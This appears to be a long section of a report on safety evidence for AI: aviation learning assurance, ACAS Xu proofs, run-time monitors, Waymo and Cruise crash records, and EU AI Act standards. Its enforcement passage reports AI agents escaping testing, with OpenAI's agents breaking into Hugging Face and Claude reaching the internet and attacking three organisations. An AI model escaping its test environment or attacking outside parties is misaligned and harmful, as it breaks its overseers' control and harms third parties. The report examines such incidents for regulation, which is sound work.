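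The FAA has objected that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and not enough on the model they deliver. It wants measurements of the finished model, including its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and data covering the whole range of valid inputs. The objection is reasonable, because a careful team can still train a bad network. But at level A no feasible number of measurements would be enough, so the argument there would have to depend largely on evidence about the development process.

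### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA replaces tracing and coverage with "learning assurance". Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on data it has not seen. Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021) presents the process as a W-shaped diagram, which adds a loop for data and training to the usual V-shaped diagram of requirements and tests. Suppose a company trains a network to find the runway in camera images and mark it on the pilot's display.

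1. **Domain of use.** The company states where the network should work, for example in daylight, with at least 5 km of visibility, on paved runways. This statement also determines which images it must collect. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have issued no guidelines on tools or methods for this step.
2. **Data requirements.** The images must represent the whole domain and have correct labels. Ten conditions, such as sun angle and runway width, with five settings each make almost ten million combinations. The company cannot photograph them all, so it has to argue that the gaps do not matter.
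3. **Training.** The network learns on the ground. The company records the data, settings and tools, so that an investigator can reconstruct how it produced any version.
4. **Verification of the frozen model.** Testers use separate images and add disturbances such as glare. They also need a numerical limit on how much worse the network may do on new images. They then check that its performance survives the move to the aircraft's smaller computer.
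5. **Monitoring in service.** The company records what the network does and looks for drift and unexpected behaviour. If it changes the aircraft's computer, it must work out which checks to repeat.

The results of step 4 are hard to convert into failures per flight hour. If the network misreads none of 10,000 independent test images, its error rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000. A two-minute approach at ten images a second produces 1,200 images, so at that error rate, and with independent errors, about 30% of approaches would include at least one misread image. The display software can discard a single misread image, but not a long run of them caused by the same low sun. Such runs are the main hazard, and testing on separate images provides little evidence of how often they occur.

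*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports criticism that developers can verify some of EASA's objectives only empirically and cannot verify others at all.

### What the ACAS Xu proofs covered

Mathematicians can do better than sampling if a network is small enough. The ACAS Xu system tells drones which way to turn to avoid other aircraft. An early prototype looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

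Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks with a program that searches for counterexamples. Each network has 300 units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. For any one combination of units that output zero, the network reduces to linear equations, and the program can determine whether any input in a given range violates the property. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to try individually, so the program rules out large groups at once. If a complete search finds no counterexample, the property holds for every input in the range, including untested ones.

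One property concerns two aircraft flying almost straight at each other. Katz and colleagues proved for 42 of the 45 networks that the advice is never "clear of conflict" under these conditions:

- the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart;
- the other aircraft is within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead and flying almost directly towards the drone;
- the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the other aircraft at 960 or more.

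Within those ranges, this proof is stronger than any number of clean trials. At a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second, the aircraft would meet in less than a second, so even the right advice would come too late if they were at the same height. The program also found a counterexample to another property, in a network that should have repeated its advice to turn gently left or reported no conflict. It ran out of time on some other checks.

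A proof about one piece of advice also does not show that a drone following a series of advisories will avoid a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and another aircraft that flies straight. Even under these favourable assumptions, they found encounters that ended in collision. The proofs about individual pieces of advice remained valid, but nobody had proved the most important property, that the drone would avoid a collision throughout an encounter.

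### A simple monitor around a learned component

Another approach is run-time assurance, in which engineers assume that the learned component will sometimes be wrong and limit the damage. A simple monitor checks the component's output or the aircraft's position, and switches control to a backup if the aircraft approaches a limit. Engineers can certify both the monitor and the backup by conventional methods. The standards body ASTM has published a practice for run-time assurance, F3269.

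Suppose a learned autopilot flies a drone at 50 metres per second and must stay inside a marked area. In a level turn banked at 30 degrees, the drone needs about 440 metres to turn away from the boundary. If the backup takes a second to react, the monitor must switch to it at least 490 metres before the boundary. The monitor can calculate this distance from the drone's position, speed and direction alone, without information about why the autopilot chose its course.

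If the autopilot alone would cross the boundary once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to stop it once in a million such cases, the drone will cross about once in a billion hours. The learned autopilot can therefore be fairly unreliable, but the monitor and backup must be extremely reliable in the situations where the autopilot errs. The calculation would not hold if a faulty sensor gave both the autopilot and the monitor the wrong position. If the monitor stepped in too early, the learned autopilot would be unavailable for much of the flight.

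The boundary is easy to monitor because engineers can specify it in coordinates. A monitor for the runway finder needs the runway's location, perhaps from satellite navigation and a map, and a monitor that must recognise a truck on the runway may need a learned model of its own. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report on a three-year US project, examined run-time assurance among other methods and still recommended new standards and certification processes for AI. EASA's 2024 guidance rules out lowering the assurance level of a learned part merely because it belongs to a larger system, so adding a monitor would not automatically make the network easier to certify.

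### Whether a large language model could qualify

According to the blog post on EASA's June draft, the draft covers language models but strictly limits how critical their tasks may be, while artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested that a tool may need no qualification if its users fully and independently verify its output. On that basis, an engineer could use an unqualified language model to draft a maintenance report, provided the report was actually verified in this way.

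The obstacles are much larger for anything that controls an aircraft. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) argues that frontier models' generality leaves them under-specified, making it harder to produce concrete safety evidence before deployment. Learning assurance also requires detailed knowledge of the training data, which most suppliers of frontier models keep secret. The FAA's emphasis on the finished model might suit these suppliers better, but the FAA also expects data that cover every valid input.

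Mathematical proof is unlikely to fill the gap soon. The main difficulty is defining the inputs and the acceptable outputs in mathematical terms. An engineer can describe a head-on encounter with five ranges of numbers, but nobody can describe every question about low fuel that way, or write "sensible advice" as an inequality. The number of possible prompts is a lesser problem, since the ACAS Xu proofs covered infinitely many inputs.

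A monitor could work if the model's task were narrow. For example, if a language model recommended airports for a flight that had to divert, conventional software could reject any airport that was closed, was out of fuel range or had too short a runway, and the crew would choose from the rest. That might be enough for an advisory function at level D. But the model could still give a fluent but false reason for preferring the worse of two acceptable airports, and these checks would not catch it.

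## Driverless cars and the proof of safety on the road

Aviation regulators set a permitted failure rate before an aircraft carries passengers. The US government sets no such rate for driverless cars, so the public evidence of their safety comes mainly from their record on the road. Most of that evidence comes from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

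### Waymo's standard

Waymo's stated goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a definition of safety that carmakers already used. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that this definition allows for some risk, since nothing is free of it, and depends on the public agreeing how much is acceptable. There is no agreed benchmark for driverless cars.

Waymo makes its argument in a safety case. Waymo (2023) sorts the hazards into architectural, behavioural and in-service operational ones. A failed brake controller would be architectural, turning across a cyclist's path would be behavioural, and a passenger leaving a door open would be operational. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes how the company approves a release. Reviewers assess the risk that would remain in the new deployment using acceptance criteria, of which Waymo (2025) counts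 twelve. Waymo wrote these criteria, and it also gathers the evidence and decides whether to approve the release.

Waymo uses its crash record to check, after approving a release, whether the approval was sound. It does not treat the record as proof that a release is safe enough. Outsiders can recalculate the record from public data, which makes it more useful to them than the approvals.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

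The most thorough independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same four urban areas. It excluded motorways, where Waymo did not yet operate without a driver.

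Waymo had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers never tell the police about more than half of their crashes. The researchers therefore read 736 crash accounts from all the driverless car companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22%, including 64 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. That gave Waymo a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

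| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Waymo car hit from the side or at an angle, or hitting another car that way | 23 | 61% lower | 41% to 74% lower |
| Waymo car rear-ended another | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Another car rear-ended the Waymo | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
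| Single vehicle | 4 | 85% lower | 60% to 94% lower |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 76% lower | 97% lower to 69% higher |
| Cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |

The overall result is far too large to be due to chance, but the figures for pedestrians and cyclists show almost nothing because they are based on only four crashes.

Waymo's own comparison fills that gap and covers all 271.3 million miles in five cities. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian and 9 that injured a cyclist, where human drivers would have had 93 and 65. They had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, close to the IIHS figure, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. They had about 3 of these serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. If the human rate is exactly right, the 95% interval for the second reduction is about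 85% to 99%.

Other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead compares the mix of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle only about an eighth as often as they were hit, while human drivers do both equally often. The companies write the crash accounts themselves, which Jang identifies as a weakness in the data. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but a language model that read only the written accounts recognised this in seven of them.

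### Objections to the comparison

**The human baseline is too easy to beat.** The human average in these figures includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues warn that beating this average does not make a car "safe", and Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human bar "way too low". If such drivers caused half of all injury crashes while driving very few of the miles, excluding them would halve the human crash rate and shrink Waymo's 82% advantage to 64%.

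Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It does compare its cars with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver in simulated conflicts. A study with the insurer Swiss Re also found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than even newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment. Both comparisons support Waymo, but neither is independent of the company.

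About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. Jang examined 167 driverless crashes serious enough to compare with police records, and 28% of them injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. The share was 44% among occupied driverless cars, so empty seats explain about 42% of the gap in severity. Waymo answers that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent. That is a good answer for avoiding violent crashes, but the injury figure would probably still be less favorable if every car carried a passenger.

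None of Waymo's five cities gets appreciable snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo replies that its figures for human drivers come from the same places, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. This makes the comparison fair in those conditions, but it provides no evidence about how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

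### How many miles it takes to say anything about deaths

American roads have had about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Take the lower figure, which is the harder one to beat. If a fleet were exactly as deadly as human drivers, its chance of driving m miles without a death would be e^(−0.000000011 × m). Setting that chance at 5%, as in any zero-failure test at 95% confidence, gives

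**m = −ln(0.05) / 0.000000011 ≈ 272 million miles**

The often quoted figure of 275 million comes from a rate of 1.09.

Waymo's fleet reached 271.3 million miles at the end of June and was adding about 4 million a week, so it passed this mark within days. By early December it had probably driven around 360 million. But the formula requires a record without deaths. Teoh and colleagues found none up to the end of 2024, but in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Nobody blames the Waymo, but the crash has to count because the figures for human drivers also include those who were not to blame.

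Motorways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, so the national rate is also the wrong comparison for a fleet that stays off them. In the IIHS data, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles.

| Fatal crashes in the fleet's record | Miles needed against a rate of 1.1 | Miles needed against a rate of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million | 136 million |
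| 1 | 431 million | 216 million |
| 2 | 572 million | 286 million |

With one or two fatal crashes, 360 million miles would be enough to prove safety against the local rate but not the national one. The local rate is the fairer comparison because it covers similar roads and counts vehicles the same way. Waymo has not claimed that its miles are enough. It publishes no separate figure for deaths and says it has driven too few miles for one.

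Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is decent evidence that the software avoids human mistakes, but a reconstruction of human crashes cannot reveal a new kind of mistake that only the software makes.

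The software also changes while the miles accumulate. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo takes 68 weeks to drive 272 million miles, and it pools the miles of every software version used in that time. Pooling is normal in studies of car safety, where the technology used to stay the same for years. For driverless cars, it means that firm evidence about deaths always describes a mixture of past versions.

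### School buses and the American recall system

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not license a model before sale. If the agency suspects a defect, it investigates and can press for a recall. Some states, including California, also require permits for driverless cars.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) recounts that NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus that had its lights flashing. Drivers must wait for such a bus because children may be crossing in front of it. Waymo updated the software in all the affected cars by 17 November and filed a recall in December.

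A year later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents the agency identified happened after the update. The cars slowed or stopped for the bus and then drove past it. NHTSA is investigating whether the repair was adequate and has not reached a conclusion. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, reports that Austin schools recorded 19 violations and Atlanta schools six, and that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March.

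None of this appears in the crash rates, because the cars created a hazard many times but no child happened to be in the way. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

Testers could check directly whether the repair worked. To show with 95% confidence that the cars now wait for at least 99 in 100 stopped buses, Waymo would need 299 encounters without a violation. Months without a citation are weaker evidence, because the number of buses the cars met is unknown and schools were closed for part of that time.

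### Britain and the United Nations

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorisation before it may drive itself. The government must set safety principles under which such vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is higher than the average of human drivers that Waymo uses, because it excludes drunk and distracted drivers. It also covers conduct that hurts nobody. A careful driver does not pass a stopped school bus, so a car that regularly did so would fall short even if it had never crashed.

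The drawback is that no crash rate can be calculated for careful drivers because, as Waymo notes, nobody records their miles. Officials will therefore have to compare behaviour in particular situations, and somebody has to decide what a careful driver would have done in each. The government planned to have the act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

The UN's vehicle regulators, whose rules apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries, have drafted a regulation on automated driving. A manufacturer would submit a safety case, and an authority would audit the case and how the company manages safety. Track and road tests would follow, and the manufacturer would have to report problems once the cars were in use. A working party agreed on the draft in January 2026, and the timetable called for a final vote in June. A regulation adopted then would normally take effect in early 2027. The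 United States does not belong to the UN approval system, so American companies would need to comply only where they sell or operate abroad.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over out of traffic, as it was programmed to do after a minor collision, and dragged the woman about 20 feet underneath it.

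Pulling over is usually right, because a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers everyone behind it. The car would have passed a test of the manoeuvre itself. The software had misread the collision, but the specification was also wrong if it let the car move without first confirming that nobody was underneath. Crash statistics would also miss the mistake, because they would include one crash with a serious injury whether or not the car had stayed still.

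Cruise then failed to tell officials clearly about the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the state's motor vehicle department concluded that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis a little over a year later. The concealment mattered because regulators depend on companies' own reports of their crashes. Waymo's figures also depend on company reports, although Waymo uses police reports to classify the most serious injuries.

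### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard, first published in 2020, for judging the safety of autonomous products. A developer who follows it writes a safety case and has an independent assessor check it. The standard lists many things that engineers have overlooked before, and the developer must address each one or explain why it does not apply. An assessor using the standard could have asked Cruise how its cars determine, after a collision, whether it is safe to move.

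The standard has no pass mark, such as a required number of test miles or a maximum rate of crashes or deaths. One reason is that it covers products as different as a robotaxi and a suitcase-sized delivery robot, which cannot sensibly share a limit. Another is that measuring a death rate would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, which a developer cannot do before the first release, while a short fixed test would encourage companies to tune their cars to it. The developer therefore has to propose its own limits and defend them. As a result, two companies can both conform while accepting quite different risks, and conformance does not tell a buyer how often a car crashes.

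Developers must also choose measurements that would reveal errors in the argument once the cars are in service. If a safety case claimed that the car always waits for a stopped school bus, a single video from Atlanta of a car driving past one would disprove it, and the developer would have to revise the case without waiting for a collision.

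## The EU AI Act and its technical standards

UL 4600 lets each developer propose its own safety limits and defend them to an assessor. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, also leaves most limits to the developer, but it is binding and carries fines. Companies that sell AI for high-risk uses, such as hiring, policing or emergency dispatch, must show that it performs well enough for its intended purpose. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but those for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

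### The two sets of duties

Software that listens to emergency calls and ranks them by urgency is high-risk under the Act. Article 9 requires a company selling such software to identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to reduce them until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. The company must also test the software against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it chooses itself beforehand, and these thresholds serve as acceptance criteria.

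The European Commission's *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life. The company must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum. As with the tank detector, a single accuracy figure would not be enough. An ambulance service needs one error rate for heart attacks ranked too low and another for sprained ankles ranked too high, but the article does not specify which metrics a company must use.

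Robustness in Article 15 means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the article suggests achieving it through backups and fail-safe plans. For example, software that passes a call to a human dispatcher when it cannot understand the caller has failed at its task, but safely. The Act's robustness therefore includes some of what engineers call safety. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in these provisions, and aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define the terms.

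*Article 55* covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, test them with simulated attacks, and assess and mitigate risks from their development, sale or use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

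In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that spells out these duties and closely resembles the AI companies' own frameworks. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers, based at least partly on what the model can do, and decides which tiers are acceptable. It then reports on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The company chooses the tiers, as in a voluntary framework, but the AI Office can challenge its choice.

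| | High-risk system | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to assess | Harm to people's health, safety or rights | Large-scale harm in the EU |
| Uses to consider | The intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | Any use, and the model's development |
| Performance | Declared accuracy and consistent results | No required level |
| Tests | Against thresholds the company fixes beforehand | Evaluations of the model, including simulated attacks |
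| Security | Resistance to tampered training data and deceptive inputs | Protection of the model and the computers it runs on |

A model's maker could meet all its duties under Article 55 without measuring how often the model misjudges an emergency call, and a company selling emergency-call software built on that model could meet Articles 9 and 15 without finding out whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

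### Building on another company's model

If the company builds its call software on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the company must provide the evidence about emergency calls, and the model's maker must provide the evidence about large-scale harm. The company also needs information that only the maker has. The European Commission's *Article 53* contains one rule on sharing that information. Article 25 contains two more, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) strengthened that article in July.

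| Rule | What the supplier owes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53, for general-purpose models | Documents that give builders "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model | The supplier may protect trade secrets, and makers of open models without systemic risk are exempt |
| Article 25(4), for suppliers of parts of a high-risk system | The information, technical access and help specified in a written agreement | The two companies negotiate the details |
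| Article 25(2), when a buyer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one | Technical documents, known failure modes and access for testing | The supplier owes nothing if it clearly ruled out such a change |

Article 25(2) contains a large exception. If an ambulance service bought an ordinary chatbot and used it to rank calls, the service would take on the legal duties of a provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's supplier would normally have to disclose the chatbot's known failure modes, but not if its terms of use clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Such terms might usefully deter some buyers, but a buyer who ignored them would know less about the chatbot's weaknesses.

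None of the three rules explicitly requires a failure rate for a particular task. The company can measure that rate itself, but it would have to do so again whenever the maker replaced the model. The Act also sets quality criteria for the data used in high-risk systems, but Article 53 requires the maker to publish only a summary of the training content. Adapting the model rarely makes the company responsible for the model itself. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, not every modification creates a new model.

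Both Article 25 rules take effect in December 2027 or later. Until then, the company can rely only on Article 53 and whatever terms it can negotiate. The AI Office will oversee the model, and a national authority will oversee the call software. If OpenAI sold the call software itself, the AI Office would oversee both.

### Harmonised standards

An engineer cannot test for "appropriate" accuracy without a more exact definition. The Act leaves such details to harmonised standards, which two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the European Commission's request. The Commission reviews each standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Companies may prove compliance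 in other ways, but that is usually harder.

The code of practice for general-purpose models has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Companies can use it to demonstrate compliance until such a standard exists, but it gives no presumption of conformity.

By early December 2026, the Commission had cited one standard written for the Act, EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything". It covers how a company governs and documents its work and controls a system over its life cycle. It sets no minimum accuracy, so a company could follow it fully and still sell emergency-call software that misses heart attacks.

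Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list from July, shows that much standardization work remained unfinished in the areas closest to reliability and safety.

| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 |
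| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development in July |
| Accuracy of language processing | ISO/IEC 23282 | In development in July |
| Robustness of neural networks | ISO/IEC 24029 series | Published internationally, which alone gives no presumption of conformity |

None of the major European drafts on the list has "robustness" in its title. The call company therefore has a finished standard for its paperwork, but no finished standard covers the two error rates the ambulance service needs.

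### Why the standards are late

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the committee could not simply adopt existing ones. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) explains that the widely used ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the Act's requirements for quality management. The normal procedure is also slow, because national bodies and others comment on the draft in an enquiry, and then a formal vote is held. Under the plan in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee can skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well.

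In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI, citing delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. The start date for uses listed in the Act, such as emergency dispatch, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The new dates may still be tight. EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry to citation, and at that pace the risk management standard would be ready around May 2027, about seven months before companies need it.

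A company that puts a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same design without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes that design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but a private hospital could still buy a system in 2031 with none of the evidence the Act requires. The exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid major improvements to old designs.

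### Functional safety and AI

International standards bodies are also working on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a protective system working correctly. For example, a camera system might stop a metal press when a hand comes too close. If the camera system is unreliable, the press is unsafe, so the camera system's reliability is a safety requirement. The main standard for such systems, IEC 61508, has four levels. For a system in continuous use, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the highest requires fewer than one in 100 million hours.

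ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI technology by whether engineers can apply methods like these:

- **Class I:** existing functional safety standards are enough.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the system needs and other methods to achieve them.
- **Class III:** no adequate methods are known.

A small network that only detects hands might belong in Class II, while a general-purpose model doing the same job would probably belong in Class III. The report offers guidance, not requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in development in July, according to Portail Qualité.

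The July amendments also changed the Act's definition of a "safety component". It now covers a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce a danger, or whose "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger people or property. The camera on the press fits both descriptions. A talking toy that correctly explains to a child how to light a fire is harder to classify, because its language software is meant to entertain and has arguably not failed.

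Machinery such as the press will get its AI requirements through the EU's machinery law, which the Commission must amend by August 2028. Aircraft and cars follow a similar route through their own laws, so EASA is writing separate rules for aviation.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Critics object that the standards committee will decide political questions. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but does not specify how much risk is acceptable. If a standard sets a limit and the Commission cites that standard, the limit gains legal force without a vote in parliament. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerns the transparency of the process and the diversity of the committee's experts.

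CEN and CENELEC answer that the enquiry is open to all national members and stakeholders. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* adds that ANEC, a consumer organisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. As a further check, the Commission reviews standards and can decline to cite any that do not reflect the law.

These are reasonable safeguards against a standard that contradicts the Act, but they are less effective when the Act leaves a question open. The faster procedure also weakens the first safeguard, because when the committee skips the formal vote, it leaves comments from the enquiry to the next version of the standard, after companies have begun to follow the current one. The objection applies only weakly to EN 18286, which concerns procedures, and much more strongly to the coming standard on risk management. The committee will make the political decision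 itself if it sets a limit for acceptable risk in that standard, or leave the decision to companies if it lets each one set its own limit.

### Military and dual-use AI

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) points out that a European laboratory in Anthropic's position could rely only on its contract, because no AI Act regulator could intervene.

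European defence AI comes under national law and policy instead, together with the international law of war. EU countries are bound by treaty to review whether each new weapon would be lawful to use. NATO's non-binding principles of 2021, much like the Pentagon's of 2020, call for well-defined uses and for testing of safety, security and robustness. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint weapons research, cannot finance lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over strikes on people. None of these sets a maximum rate of wrong targets.

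The Act's military exclusion covers AI systems but does not mention models, so a general-purpose model sold openly in the EU remains subject to Article 55 even if an army also uses it. But if a contractor builds a targeting system on that model for the army alone, the Act does not require the contractor to show that the system is accurate or robust. The AI Office would have evidence about the model's pathogen and cyberattack risks, while the defence ministry's own rules would determine whether there was any evidence about the system selecting wrong targets. It is less clear whether Article 55 would apply to a version of the model sold only to armed forces.

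### Enforcement, and the agents that escaped

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its maker up to 3% of yearly worldwide sales, or €15 million if that is more. The July amendments also let the AI Office inspect business premises when it investigates AI systems under its supervision.

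The first cases may concern tests rather than products. The Commission is looking at the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a similar case at Anthropic, where Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. It asked both companies for information in October. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

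Whether the Act covers these incidents is uncertain, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted at the start of the inquiry. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act does not cover models used for research or development before they go on the market. However, Article 55 explicitly includes risks from a model's development. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also says that an exception for models used purely inside a company does not extend to those with systemic risk.

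The Commission's argument may depend largely on whether the models were already on sale when they escaped. If they were, it could argue that their makers had failed to assess a risk from a product on the market. If not, it would have to show that the duty to assess risks from development begins before release, which is hard to reconcile with the research exemption.

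## Proposals for joining the two kinds of evidence

Under the EU's AI Act, the maker of a model gathers evidence about large-scale harm, and a company that builds on the model gathers evidence about its errors, but nobody has to combine the two. American engineers and researchers have proposed several ways to give both kinds of evidence to the official who decides whether to use a system. None of the proposals sets a maximum failure rate.

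These proposals are easier to test on a hypothetical case. Suppose an army wants an assistant, built on a commercial frontier model, that reads medics' notes after an attack and ranks the casualties for evacuation. A medic checks and approves the list. The army needs to know how often a badly wounded soldier ends up too low on the list. The model's developer has evidence about pathogens, cyberattacks and jailbreaks, but none about this kind of error.

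### A shared vocabulary

In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed that the Pentagon take most of its terms for AI from NIST, whose risk framework was then a draft. The Pentagon's 2020 principles use "reliable" to cover safety, security and effectiveness, which engineers have to test separately. CSET would replace that term with NIST's "reliability", meaning consistent performance over time. Under this definition, a model that must recognise 99.99% of mobile missile carriers becomes unreliable if it later recognises only 98%, even if it was excellent when it was tested.

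CSET would also replace "governable" with "safe". A governable system is one that people can switch off when it misbehaves, and NIST's draft listed the ability to shut down a system as one approach to safety. The Pentagon would keep "responsible" and "traceable", because they describe duties of its commanders and staff.

The change to "reliability" would help, since a contract could then require something a supplier can measure. The change to "safe" is less convincing, because an off switch doesn't help if the assistant ranks a bleeding soldier last and the medic doesn't notice. NSPM-11's "controllable" is a closer match for "governable".

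NSPM-11 also shows that splitting a broad term, as the proposal does, risks losing part of its meaning. The memorandum uses the narrower definition of reliability without listing safety separately, so the old principle's safety requirement is no longer on the list.

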